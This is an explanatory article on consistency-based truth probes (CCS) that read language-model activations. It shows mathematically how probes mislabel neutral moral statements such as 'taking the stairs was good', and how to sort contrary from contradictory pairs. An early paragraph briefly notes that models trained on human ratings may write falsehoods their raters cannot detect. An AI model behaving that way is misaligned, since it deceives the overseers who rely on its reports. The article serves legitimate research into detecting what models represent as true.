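# Contrary and contradictory value statements in consistency-based truth probes

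## What a consistency-based truth probe is and what it assumes about a pair of statements

A consistency-based truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's activations to estimate whether the model represents a statement as true. Activations are the long vectors of numbers that the model computes at every layer for every token (a word or a piece of one) as it processes text. The probe takes one of these vectors and returns a number between 0 and 1. Most of these probes are linear. Training finds a single direction in the space of activations, the probe measures how far a given activation lies along that direction, and a sigmoid function converts the measurement to a number between 0 and 1.

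People ordinarily train such a probe by collecting statements, labeling each one true or false, and fitting the direction that best separates the two groups. This requires knowing which statements are true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method for cases where people don't know the answers. Model outputs can be unreliable in these cases, because a model that learns to imitate human text also learns human mistakes, and one that learns from human ratings may end up writing falsehoods that the raters can't detect. The method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), replaces labels with a logical constraint. It takes pairs of statements that should have opposite truth values and searches for a direction along which the two statements in each pair come out opposite.

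CCS therefore depends on the two statements in each pair having opposite truth values. "Cats are mammals" and "cats are not mammals" must have opposite truth values, but "the act was good" and "the act was bad" can both be false, because an act can be neither. Evaluative and moral language is full of pairs like good and bad, and anyone who uses them with CCS assumes, usually without noticing, that exactly one statement in each pair is true.

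### Three ways for two statements to be opposed

The definitions of contradictories, contraries and subcontraries here follow *The Traditional Square of Opposition* (1997), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Two statements are contradictories if they cannot both be true and cannot both be false. They are contraries if they cannot both be true but can both be false, and subcontraries if they cannot both be false but can both be true. Each relation's column in the table gives its truth table.

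| A | B | Contradictories | Contraries | Subcontraries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | impossible | impossible | possible |
| true | false | possible | possible | possible |
| false | true | possible | possible | possible |
| false | false | impossible | possible | impossible |

*Contradiction* (2006), also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an everyday example of each. "She is sitting" and "she is not sitting" are contradictories. "He is happy" and "he is sad" are contraries, since many people are neither at any given moment. "Some Greeks are bald" and "some Greeks aren't bald" are subcontraries, because both are true and they could not both be false as long as there are any Greeks. The entry also lists "Socrates is good" and "Socrates is bad" among the uncontroversial contraries.

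The law of non-contradiction rules out the top row of the table, where both statements are true. The law of excluded middle rules out the bottom row, where both are false. Contradictories satisfy both laws, while contraries satisfy only the first. Suber, in *Non-Contradiction and Excluded Middle*, summarizes the laws as "not both" and "not neither", and notes that both are needed to get "exactly one". He adds that people often mistake either law for the other, or for the two combined. The mistake is easy to make because, in ordinary two-valued logic, the laws are equivalent when applied to a statement and its own negation. They are no longer equivalent when some other statement replaces the negation.

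Aristotle thought that only whole statements could be contradictories, not words, because any two words can both fail to apply to a thing. His example was "Socrates is sick" and "Socrates is well". Every living person is either sick or well, but if Socrates does not exist, both statements are false and "Socrates is not sick" is true. A list of antonyms is therefore not necessarily a list of contradictories, even when the antonyms seem to cover every case.

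### How CCS works

For each question in a set, CCS has the experimenter write two texts, one ending in each possible answer. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Are cats mammals? Yes." and "Are cats mammals? No." The two texts form a contrast pair, which Burns and colleagues write as x⁺ and x⁻. The experimenter runs both through the language model, whose weights stay fixed, and records the activation at the last token of each. Burns and colleagues used the final layer's activations by default, though the middle layers worked better for some models.

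The two activations come from texts that differ in their last word, "Yes" or "No", and in whether they are true. Only the truth difference is of interest, but the word difference is easier to find. A probe that detected only the word "Yes" would give opposite answers on every pair without detecting whether the statement about cats was true. Mean-centring removes what the two answer words contribute on average. The experimenter averages the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtracts that average from each of them, then does the same for the "No" texts. Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations, but describe this as less essential.

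The probe itself computes

p(x) = σ(θ·φ(x) + b)

where φ(x) is the centred activation, θ is the direction, b is a constant and σ is the sigmoid. Write p⁺ for the output on the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the output on the "No" text. Training adjusts θ and b to make the following sum small, on average over all the pairs:

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term, the consistency loss, is small when the two outputs add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. On its own, it has a useless solution: output 0.5 for everything. The right-hand term, the confidence loss, prevents this because it is small only when at least one of the two outputs is near zero. It also has a useless solution (output 0 for everything), which the consistency loss prevents. Burns and colleagues ran the training ten times from random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss.

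To answer a question after training, CCS averages the two available estimates of "Yes":

½(p⁺ + 1 − p⁻)

A value above 0.5 counts as one answer and a value below it as the other. (Nothing in the loss settles which end means "true", so for evaluation Burns and colleagues tried both readings and kept the more accurate.)

This example uses invented numbers and a dataset of two questions, "Are cats mammals?" and "Are salmon mammals?". It assumes that training has already found a direction, with b equal to zero. The raw score is how far each activation lies along that direction before centring.

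| Text | Raw score | Average for that answer | Centred score | Probe output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes. | 5.2 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 0.90 |
| Are cats mammals? No. | −1.4 | 0.6 | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| Are salmon mammals? Yes. | 0.8 | 3.0 | −2.2 | 0.10 |
| Are salmon mammals? No. | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.88 |

For the cats, the consistency loss is (0.90 + 0.12 − 1)² = 0.0004 and the confidence loss is 0.12² = 0.0144, for a total of 0.0148. A probe that output 0.5 for both statements would have a total of 0.25. The prediction for the cats is ½(0.90 + 1 − 0.12) = 0.89, so the answer is "Yes". For the salmon it is ½(0.10 + 1 − 0.88) = 0.11, so the answer is "No". Without centring, the sigmoid would turn the raw salmon scores of 0.8 and 2.6 into 0.69 and 0.93, and both answers about salmon would look true.

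Fry and colleagues advise against reading 0.89 as the model's degree of belief that cats are mammals. The prediction exceeds 0.5 exactly when p⁺ is larger than p⁻. Because the sigmoid always rises, this happens exactly when θ·(φ⁺ − φ⁻) is positive, where φ⁺ and φ⁻ are the two centred activations and the constant b has cancelled out. The verdict is therefore a comparison between the two statements, and one always scores higher except in an exact tie. The size of the outputs also did not track accuracy in their tests. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, a probe on the encoder half of a model called UnifiedQA gave much more confident outputs than a probe on the decoder half, but it was right only 52.3% of the time, compared with 97.8% for the decoder probe.

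The confidence loss also does more than it was designed to do. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained probes on Llama-2-7b with each loss term removed in turn, using a symmetric confidence loss that also counts outputs near 1 as confident. On a dataset of statements about cities, accuracy was 99% with full CCS, 98% with only the confidence loss, and 70% with only the consistency loss. They then blocked the 0.5 solution by other means, fixing the length of θ and removing directions in which the data do not vary at all, but accuracy was still only 67%. Their explanation is that the confidence loss pulls the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. Without it, the probe can settle on a direction with almost no variation, where the outputs for each pair sum to about one only because every output is near 0.5. Removing the confidence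 loss to avoid its assumptions may therefore leave a probe that doesn't work.

### "Mutually exclusive" is weaker than "exactly one true"

In their main text, Burns and colleagues discuss "clear-cut" questions, whose answer cannot be both "Yes" and "No" because each is the negation of the other. They infer that the probability of "Yes" should be one minus the probability of "No", which is sound for a yes/no question with a definite answer. In a footnote, they relax the requirement that the answers be negations of each other. CCS technically needs only "two mutually exclusive answers", such as the labels "positive" and "negative" for the sentiment of a review.

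Mutually exclusive means "not both". Contraries pass that test. They do not support the inference to probabilities that sum to one, because if A and B exclude each other then

P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) ≤ 1

and the sum reaches one only when nothing is left over. Suppose an act has a 50% chance of being good, a 20% chance of being bad and a 30% chance of being neither. The first two numbers add up to 0.7, and there is nothing inconsistent about that.

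The footnote requires only that the two statements not both be true, but the loss is built for pairs in which exactly one is true. Both terms of the loss are squares, so the total is zero only if each term is zero. The confidence loss is zero only if one output is 0, and the consistency loss then forces the other output to be 1. The best possible outputs are therefore (1, 0) and (0, 1), which match the two rows of the truth table that are possible for contradictories. Contraries can also both be false, which corresponds to (0, 0), where the consistency loss alone is 1.

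Burns and colleagues state the stronger assumption openly. They remark that the confidence loss can equally well be read as imposing the law of excluded middle, which they gloss as every statement being either true or false. (Strictly, that gloss is the principle of bivalence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes from excluded middle while granting that people often conflate them.) But the confidence loss, min(p⁺, p⁻)², is zero at (0, 0), so it penalises two outputs that are both high and allows two statements that are both false. Only the consistency loss rules out the second case. This matters to anyone who wants to adapt the objective, because contraries that are both false violate the consistency loss, not the confidence loss as the published reading would suggest.

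Later descriptions of the method vary in how strictly they state the condition. Fry and colleagues describe contrast pairs as statements and their "logical opposites", then say in the next sentence that the pairs are formed from two mutually exclusive answers, as if the two descriptions were equivalent. Schouten and Bloem are more careful and define a pair as an assertion and a denial of a single proposition, which we know to have opposite truth values. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) uses a safe example, "Cats are mammals" followed by "Yes" or "No", in which the two answers are logical opposites.

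Several of the prompts give the footnote some support because they name both labels and present a choice "between" them, as in "Between positive and negative, the sentiment of this example is positive". A reader may well take that as a question about which label fits better, in which case exactly one answer is right unless there is a tie. This defence doesn't apply to a pair of free-standing statements such as "the act was good" and "the act was bad", where nobody has asked which label fits better.

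### Why the original experiments never met the problem

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten existing datasets. In each, exactly one answer per pair was right, but the reasons for this were quite different between datasets.

| Datasets | The two answers | Why exactly one was right |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, QNLI, RTE | "yes" and "no" to one question | the answers are contradictories |
| COPA, Story Cloze, PIQA | two candidate sentences | the task is to pick the better one |
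| AG News, DBpedia | two topic labels | the experimenters always included the correct label |
| IMDB, Amazon | "positive" and "negative" | the datasets contain no middling reviews |

The topic datasets give the clearest examples of contraries. AG News sorts news articles into world politics, sports, business, and science and technology. If each article gets only one label, "this article is about sports" and "this article is about business" can't both be true, but both are false for an article about an election. Burns and colleagues paired the correct label for each article with a randomly chosen wrong one and shuffled the order. They did the same with DBpedia, which has fourteen classes that do not overlap. If they had drawn both labels at random, only 2 out of every *k* pairs would have included the correct one, where *k* is the number of labels. That is half the pairs for AG News and one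 in seven for DBpedia. In the rest, both statements would have been false.

Building a benchmark this way is acceptable, because CCS didn't use information about which label was correct. But someone had to know the correct label to build the pair, and nobody can do that when applying CCS to questions that no one can answer.

The neutral reviews had been removed years earlier, when the review datasets were built. Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis*, assembled the IMDB collection from film reviews with scores out of ten. They labelled scores of 4 or less as negative and 7 or more as positive, and left out the reviews in between, though they kept some neutral reviews in a separate, unlabelled set. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Amazon Review Polarity* describes a similar cut for the Amazon collection, with one and two stars as negative, four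 and five as positive, and three-star reviews ignored. "Positive" and "negative" are contraries when applied to reviews in general, but they behave like contradictories in these datasets because the reviews that might have been neither were left out.

In the main 2022 result, CCS reached a mean accuracy of 71.2%, against 67.2% for calibrated zero-shot, which means asking the model directly and then adjusting its answers so that each label comes up equally often. The mean covers all ten datasets but only five of the six models. Burns and colleagues left out the sixth, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. CCS beat calibrated zero-shot on four of the five models and scored about two points lower on RoBERTa. Logistic regression trained with labels, the ordinary kind of probe, reached 83.7%, so CCS recovered much but not all of what a probe could find with labels.

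Two further results suggested that CCS was more than a trick with labels. When Burns and colleagues put a string of absurd wrong answers before each question, UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. They concede that correct answers in the same position had a similar effect, so it is not clear that the model was imitating falsehood. Probes also transferred between tasks. A probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, slightly above the average for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. Burns and colleagues took this transfer as a sign that models have a general representation of truth, and guessed that the reviews made good training data because right and wrong answers differ so sharply there. They differ sharply partly because the dataset excludes three-star reviews.

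These figures don't measure how the probe handles pairs with a third possibility, since the tests contained none. Burns and colleagues leave questions whose answers "aren't clear-cut" to future work. Later work has questioned what the probe finds even for clean factual pairs. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, review arguments that it can detect features other than truth. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, showed that a direction which separates facts from falsehoods at the start of a conversation can give the opposite classification a few turns later.

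## What the training objective does when both statements are false

Take ten acts. Three are good: returning a lost wallet, giving blood and pushing a stranger's broken-down car off the road. Three are bad: stealing a bicycle, cheating a friend out of money and kicking a dog. The other four are neither: taking the stairs, humming on a bus, repainting a fence the same colour and eating the last biscuit. Each act X gives the contrast pair "X was good" and "X was bad". For the six good and bad acts exactly one statement is true, as CCS assumes. For the four neutral cases both are false. (Someone may want to argue about the biscuit, but the calculations need only the counts.)

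We also assume that the language model represents all of this correctly, so a probe could in principle read off the right truth value for each of the twenty statements. Any mistake the probe makes is then due to its training objective.

### The loss on a neutral pair

This example ignores mean-centring and assumes the probe's outputs can reach exactly 0 and 1, which a sigmoid only approaches. The correct outputs for taking the stairs are (0, 0), which have a loss of 1, all from the consistency term. Both terms are 0 if the probe outputs (1, 0), which classifies taking the stairs as good, or (0, 1), which classifies it as bad, so on a neutral pair like this one, either wrong answer has a lower loss than the correct one.

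A probe might also give the two statements the same output, *k*. The loss is then

(2k − 1)² + k² = 5k² − 4k + 1

which is lowest at k = 0.4, where it equals 0.2. Three probes can now be compared on the ten acts. The "nearer pole" probe calls every act either good or bad, and sends each neutral act to whichever side it leans towards.

| Probe | Loss on each clear pair | Loss on each neutral pair | Average over ten acts |
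|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Constant, 0.4 for everything | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Nearer pole | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whatever the activations are, training can produce a constant probe by setting the direction θ to zero and the constant b to about −0.41, which makes the sigmoid return 0.4 for every text. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) pointed out this minimum at 0.4 in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, crediting an earlier post by Roger. They attribute it to the confidence loss, which ignores outputs near 1, and propose the symmetric version that Schouten and Bloem later used. With that version, the best constant output is 0.4 or 0.6, and the loss at both is still 0.2. A neutral pair with the correct outputs still has a loss of 1, so the correction does not help with neutral cases.

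If a share *n* of the pairs is neutral, the truthful probe's average loss is *n*, and the constant probe beats it once *n* exceeds 20%. (Schouten and Bloem write the probe without b. A constant probe can then output only 0.5, with a loss of 0.25, and the threshold rises to 25%.)

Neutral shares above 20% are easy to reach in ordinary text. *EMONA* (2024), a dataset of moral opinions about events in news articles, has 45,199 annotated event mentions, of which 9,613 (about 21%) carry a moral label. If we treat events without a moral label as neither good nor bad, which is only roughly right, the neutral share is 79%. Someone who picks acts by hand can set the share to any value.

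The 20% threshold applies only to a truthful probe that is fully confident, and training is free to find one that hedges. Suppose a probe reads nothing but truth. It must then give the same output, *q*, to every false statement, whether the statement belongs to a clear pair or a neutral one. If it gives 1 − *q* to every true statement, clear pairs have no consistency loss, and the average loss is

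(1 − n)q² + n(5q² − 4q + 1)

This average loss is lowest at q = 2n/(1 + 4n), where it equals n/(1 + 4n). For the ten acts, the probe outputs 0.31 for false statements and 0.69 for true ones, with an average loss of 0.15. The loss stays below the constant probe's 0.2 for any neutral share under 100%, so neutral cases don't have to drive the probe to a constant. But a truth-reading probe becomes less confident as the neutral share grows, and at 79% its loss is 0.19, hardly better than ignoring the activations.

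The nearer-pole probe is the more serious competitor because its loss is 0 at every neutral share. Farquhar and colleagues proved that any division of the questions into two groups gives zero CCS loss if the probe outputs (1, 0) for one group and (0, 1) for the other. Ten acts can be divided in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, all of them optimal. They used this result to argue that the loss can't distinguish the true division from the other optimal ones. Neutral cases make the problem worse because the acts then come in three kinds, so no division into two groups describes them correctly.

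Which of the 1,024 a probe learns depends on which features it can easily read from the activations. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. A substantial number of CCS runs learned to tell the two words apart perfectly, while their accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. For evaluative statements, the easily read feature is likely to be valence.

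Pairs in which both statements are true have an even higher loss. This happens with some subcontraries, such as "it was permissible to go" and "it was permissible to stay", which are both true of most parties. The outputs (1, 1) have a consistency loss of 1 and a confidence loss of 1, for a total of 2, so the constant probe has a lower average loss than a confident truthful one once such pairs exceed 10% of the data. The symmetric confidence loss does make a difference here, because it is 0 when both outputs are 1 and so reduces the total to 1.

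### Three different situations, one prediction

Even if training did produce the truthful probe, the usual prediction, ½(p⁺ + 1 − p⁻), would still not identify the neutral cases, because it depends only on the difference between the two outputs.

| Outputs | Meaning | CCS loss | Prediction | Sum of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | the act was good | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | the act was bad | 0 | 0 | 1 |
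| (0, 0) | neither statement is true | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | both statements are true | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | the probe can't tell | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

A prediction of 0.5 can therefore mean that the act is neutral, that both statements are true, or that the probe is uncertain. Discarding all predictions near 0.5 as uncertain may remove acts that the model classifies with confidence. In practice the probe's two outputs are never exactly equal, so a cut-off at 0.5 labels each neutral act good or bad based on a tiny difference between them.

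The two outputs sum to 0 when both statements are rated false, 2 when both are rated true, and 1 when the probe is uncertain about both. An ordinary clear pair also sums to 1, so the difference between the outputs is needed as well. Together, the sum and the difference identify every row of the table. Anyone running CCS on evaluative statements should at least save both outputs and not just the prediction.

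### What mean-centring changes

Now suppose we restore mean-centring, and the probe's direction scores true statements +1 and false ones −1. Three of the ten "good" statements are true and seven are false, so they average −0.4. The "bad" statements also average −0.4. Centring therefore adds 0.4 to every score. The constant b can cancel this shift, so the losses worked out above still hold.

When good and bad acts are not equally common, the probe assigns every neutral act to the rarer pole. Suppose ten acts comprise two good, four neutral and four bad, and each statement scores +1 if true and −1 if false. The scores average −0.6 for "X was good" and −0.2 for "X was bad". A neutral act scores −1 on both statements, so subtracting these averages leaves it with −0.4 on "X was good" and −0.8 on "X was bad". The verdict goes to the higher score, so the probe calls all four neutral acts good. In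 general, if *g* and *b* are the shares of good and bad acts, a neutral act's centred score on "X was good" exceeds its centred score on "X was bad" by 2(*b* − *g*).

A direction that codes valence has the same problem. After centring, its scores are relative to the average act in the dataset, so "good" means "better than average". If most of the acts are serious crimes, a minor wrong such as parking badly might count as good.

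Burns and colleagues balanced the labels in their tests, so they had no reason to run into this. Real collections of moral text are seldom balanced. In the three most common moral dimensions in *EMONA* (care, fairness and authority), negative labels are two or three times as frequent as positive ones. A probe trained on centred activations from such text would tend to classify neutral events as good, even if its direction matched the truth direction exactly.

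### Why neutral cases favour valence over truth

The CCS loss depends on how steep the sigmoid is and where training starts, which makes it awkward for comparing two directions. Schouten and Bloem propose a simpler criterion, which they call relative contrast consistency. Along a good direction, the two centred scores in a pair should be opposite, so their sum should hardly vary from pair to pair. To exclude directions where the sum hardly varies only because the scores themselves hardly vary, they require the variance of the sum to be small relative to the variance of the scores.

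A slightly simpler ratio gives the same ranking of directions:

R = variance of the sum / variance of the difference

A lower R is better. R is 0 if the scores in every pair are exact opposites and 1 if they are unrelated. The variances of the sum and the difference add up to twice the sum of the two sides' variances, so Schouten and Bloem's ratio equals 2R/(1 + R), which rises with R.

There are two reasons to think that R is a fair guide to what CCS itself does. When Schouten and Bloem solved directly for the direction with the best relative contrast in Llama-2-7b, its accuracy almost exactly matched that of CCS on the datasets where CCS gave stable results, for example 94% for both on Amazon reviews and 87% for both on IMDB reviews. Fry and colleagues came at it from another side. They trained probes to minimise

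(λ − 1) × (mean square of the difference) + λ × (mean square of the sum)

where λ sets the balance between the two parts. With λ chosen to match CCS, the directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.63 to the ones CCS found (1 would mean identical directions). Separate CCS runs had an average similarity of only 0.78 to one another, so 0.63 is fairly close.

The table compares two directions on the original ten acts, of which three are good, four neutral and three bad. One codes truth, with +1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one. The other is linear in valence. It scores "X was good" by how far the act's valence lies above the threshold for being good, and "X was bad" by how far the valence lies below the threshold for being bad. Good acts have a valence of 1, neutral acts 0 and bad acts −1, and the thresholds are the same for every act. The scores in the table are centred,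 with the score on "X was good" listed first.

| Acts | Truth: scores | Sum | Difference | Valence: scores | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 good | 1.4, −0.6 | 0.8 | 2 | 1, −1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 neutral | −0.6, −0.6 | −1.2 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 bad | −0.6, 1.4 | 0.8 | −2 | −1, 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Variance | | 0.96 | 2.4 | | 0 | 2.4 |

R is 0.96/2.4 = 0.4 for truth and 0 for valence. Fry and colleagues' loss gives the same ordering for any λ above 0, because truth and valence have identical differences and only truth has sums that vary.

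The general result is just as simple. Let a share *n* of the acts be neutral and let the rest be half good and half bad. Along the truth direction, before centring, the sum is 0 for clear pairs and −2 for neutral ones, so its variance is 4n(1 − n). The difference is +2 or −2 for clear pairs and 0 for neutral ones, so its variance is 4(1 − n). Dividing,

R = 4n(1 − n) / 4(1 − n) = n

For valence, the act's own valence enters the two scores with opposite signs and cancels. What remains in the sum is minus the width of the neutral zone, the distance between the threshold for "bad" and the threshold for "good". If that width is the same for every act, the sum is constant and R is 0 for every *n*. Judged by relative contrast, then, valence beats truth whenever there are any neutral cases at all, and its lead grows in step with their number. (If good and bad acts are unequal in number, truth does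 slightly worse. For two good, four neutral and four bad acts its R is 0.43.)

The valence direction here has to measure how well the word "good" or "bad" fits the act, as a matter of degree, so that its score rises with the act's valence in one text of the pair and falls in the other. If it measured only the act's valence, both texts would get the same score, so the sum would vary and the difference would be 0, which is the worst possible result. A probe that measures fit gives sensible answers for the wallet and the dog. It also rates taking the stairs as slightly good or slightly bad, and its prediction doesn't show that this verdict differs in kind from the other two.

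When *n* is 0, R is 0 for both directions, and they classify every act the same way. The Amazon and IMDB datasets leave out middling reviews, so a probe's accuracy on these datasets can't show which direction it found.

### Where the toy model fails

The argument assumes that the model contains a direction that is close to linear in valence. The evidence for this is reasonable but indirect. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) extracted a valence direction from each of 14 language models by averaging their activations over short emotional stories. The direction correlated above 0.85 with a reference measure of human valence judgements in all six sizes of Qwen3 and in Mistral-7B, but it was too weak to detect in three older, small models. Sentiment could also be detected without this direction. When the experimenters removed it from Qwen3-4B and retrained a sentiment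 classifier on what was left, the classifier's score fell only from 0.909 to 0.907, where 0.5 is chance. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) found such a direction without positive or negative labels, using only about nine category names and 450 unlabelled sentences. But both papers measured the valence of a text, and CCS needs a direction for how well an evaluative word fits an act. A model with a direction for text valence probably has one for this fit too, but these results do not establish that it does.

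**Nonlinear coding.** Truth and linear valence are two ends of a range. Suppose a direction gives +1 and −1 to the statements in clear pairs and some value *m* to both statements about a neutral act. Then R = m²n, where *m* is −1 if the direction codes truth and 0 if it codes valence linearly. If *m* is −0.5, the direction places "taking the stairs was good" halfway between 0 and the value for a plainly false statement, and R for the ten acts is 0.1. This direction still does better than truth, but by less than linear valence does.

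The only direct evidence on where neutral text sits comes from a different kind of model. *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?* (Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues, 2026) studied a single sentence-embedding model and found that neutral sentences lie to one side of the line from negative to positive, so the whole set forms a curve. Scores along the line still had correlations of 0.64 to 0.70 with human ratings across three collections of text. A linear probe can also ignore a sideways displacement by choosing a direction at right angles to it. So the curve doesn't refute the toy model, but it is a reason not to treat neutrality as only the midpoint of valence.

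People may accept a wide neutral zone for table manners and almost none for the treatment of children. The sum along the valence direction then varies with the width of the zone, and R is no longer 0. If both thresholds of the zone move up or down together, as when a whole subject has higher standards, the width and the sum stay the same. In the ten-act example, valence falls behind truth only if the widths have a standard deviation above 0.98. Each width must lie between 0 and 2 so that only the neutral acts fall inside the zone. The standard deviation therefore can't exceed 1, and varying thresholds would almost never put truth ahead. With real acts spread all along the scale, widths could vary more, and valence might fall behind truth.

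**Few neutral cases.** The advantage of valence is only as large as *n*, the share of neutral cases. If each score along the valence direction has independent noise with standard deviation *s*, and the truth direction has none, valence loses its advantage once s² exceeds 2n. For the ten acts, that takes a standard deviation of 0.89, nearly as large as the distance between a neutral act and a good one. With 5% neutral cases, 0.32 is enough. The outcome then depends on which feature the model represents more cleanly and which varies more, since the confidence loss pulls CCS towards directions of high variance. Valence can also outrank truth without neutral cases. Schouten and Bloem found that a sentiment direction did so on COPA, where one of the two answers is always right.

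The comparison also assumes that truth and valence have separate directions, and they may not. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to support or oppose 175 value statements and took the direction along which its activations varied most. Scores along this direction had a correlation of 0.96 with scores along a separately derived direction based on judgements of whether words are positive or negative, and 0.995 with scores along another based on simple facts about the order of the alphabet. Pushing activations along the original direction changed the model's answers to factual questions as well as its preferences. The researchers conclude that one axis carries both valence and assent.

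If they are right, a probe trained on evaluative pairs finds the same axis whether it tracks truth or valence. The value of *m* on that axis then matters, because it shows whether the model represents "taking the stairs was good" as clearly false or as something in between. Statements about the alphabet can't settle this, since each is clearly true or clearly false.

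## Sorting value judgements: good, bad, better and neither

Neutral cases cause trouble when the two statements in a pair can both be false, so anyone who builds a probe should sort the pairs before training it, according to whether the statements can both be true and whether they can both be false. Contradictories cannot both be true and cannot both be false. Contraries can both be false but cannot both be true, while subcontraries can both be true but cannot both be false. A pair whose statements can both be true and can also both be false belongs to none of these three types.

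An easy way to tell whether two words are contrary or contradictory is to put them into "both … and" and "neither … nor" and see whether the result makes sense. Ruytenbeek, Verheyen and Spector (2017), in *Asymmetric inference towards the antonym*, compare a novelist's description of a man who was "neither short nor tall", which is coherent, with "This integer is neither even nor odd", which is a contradiction. "It was neither good nor bad" is coherent too. People also say "It was both good and bad" about films and holidays, but they mean good in some respects and bad in others. Both statements in a pair should be about the same thing, at the same time and in the same respect.

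Whether two terms are contradictories also depends on what the dataset contains. "Even" and "odd" are contradictories for integers, but a chair is neither. Anyone who relies on restricting the data in this way, as Burns and colleagues did with the film reviews, should state the restriction and check that new data satisfy it.

A single example, such as taking the stairs, is enough to show that something can be neither good nor bad. It is harder to show that there are no neutral cases, since failing to think of one doesn't prove that none exist.

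### The seven relations of natural logic

Some pairs of evaluative statements are not opposed, and a fuller list of relations helps to classify them. MacCartney and Manning give one in *An extended model of natural logic*, developed for computer systems that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They treat the meaning of a word as the set of things it applies to, and the meaning of a statement as the set of possible situations in which it is true. Two sets x and y divide everything there is (U) into four regions: in both, in x only, in y only, and in neither. Each region is either empty or not, which makes sixteen combinations. Nine of them require a word that applies to nothing or to everything, and MacCartney and Manning set these aside as rare in everyday speech, leaving seven relations.

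| Relation | Definition | Evaluative example | Name used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | x = y | "A is better than B", "B is worse than A" | |
| Forward entailment | x ⊂ y | "excellent", "good" | |
| Reverse entailment | x ⊃ y | "good", "excellent" | |
| Negation | x ∩ y = ∅ and x ∪ y = U | "good", "not good" | contradictories |
| Alternation | x ∩ y = ∅ and x ∪ y ≠ U | "good", "bad" | contraries |
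| Cover | x ∩ y ≠ ∅ and x ∪ y = U | "not good", "not bad" | subcontraries |
| Independence | all other cases | "kind", "surprising" | |

The two sorting questions are whether the statements can both be true and whether they can both be false. The answers identify negation, alternation and cover. The other four relations all get two yeses, and none of them makes a usable contrast pair. Equivalence is the worst, because the two statements always have the same truth value and a consistency loss would train the probe to give them opposite values.

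MacCartney and Manning classify antonyms such as "hot" and "cold" as alternation, and note that most antonym pairs are not negations because they "do not exclude the middle".

Adding "not" to both members of a contrary pair turns it into a subcontrary pair. "Taking the stairs was not good" and "taking the stairs was not bad" are both true. This is an easy mistake when generating extra training pairs from a template, and it is serious because the CCS loss for two true statements is twice the loss for two false ones.

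A pair's relation also cannot always be inferred from other pairs. In some cases it can. For example, "good" excludes "bad", and "bad" is the contradictory of "not bad", so "good" entails "not bad". But "bad" excludes both "good" and "excellent", and those two are compatible. Of the 49 ways to combine two of the seven relations, 17 do not determine the resulting relation.

### Why "good" and "bad" leave a gap

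Kennedy and McNally develop the standard explanation of gradable adjectives, which place things on a scale, in *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates* (2005). "Taller" compares two positions on the scale, while "tall" means that a thing's height reaches some standard. As Ruytenbeek and colleagues describe, the opposites "tall" and "short" use the same scale but have separate standards, so a person whose height falls between the two standards is neither.

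For "good" and "bad", let v(x) be the value of an act x, and let the two standards be θ_good and θ_bad, with θ_bad below θ_good. Then

x is good if v(x) ≥ θ_good

x is bad if v(x) ≤ θ_bad

No act can be both good and bad, and any act between the two standards is neither. "Not good" covers every act below θ_good, including both bad and neutral acts. The table uses invented values, with standards at 3 and −3.

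| Act | Value | good | bad | not good | not bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| returning a lost wallet | 6 | true | false | false | true |
| taking the stairs | 0 | false | false | true | true |
| stealing a bicycle | −7 | false | true | true | false |

Some opposites have no gap between them. Kennedy and McNally point out that certain adjectives take their standard from an end of the scale rather than from the context. A towel is wet if it has some moisture and dry if it has none, so there is nothing in between. "Flawed" and "flawless" work the same way for anything that can have flaws, as long as people use "flawless" strictly. The surest way to form an opposite with no gap is to add "not". De Clercq and Vanden Wyngaerd (2018) observe that everyone is either tall or not tall, with no neutral area.

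The prefix "un-" doesn't mean the same thing as "not". Mazzarella and Gotzner (2021), in *The polarity asymmetry of negative strengthening*, classify "happy" and "unhappy" as contraries, since a person's mood can be neither. "Kind" and "unkind" are also contraries, since an act such as humming on a bus is neither.

The standard for calling something good or bad depends on its comparison class, the set of things the speaker is comparing it with. An essay can be good for a ten-year-old and bad for a professor, so "the essay was good" and "the essay was bad" can both be true if the comparison class changes between them. A template should name the class ("for a ten-year-old's essay") or at least make sure both texts suggest the same one.

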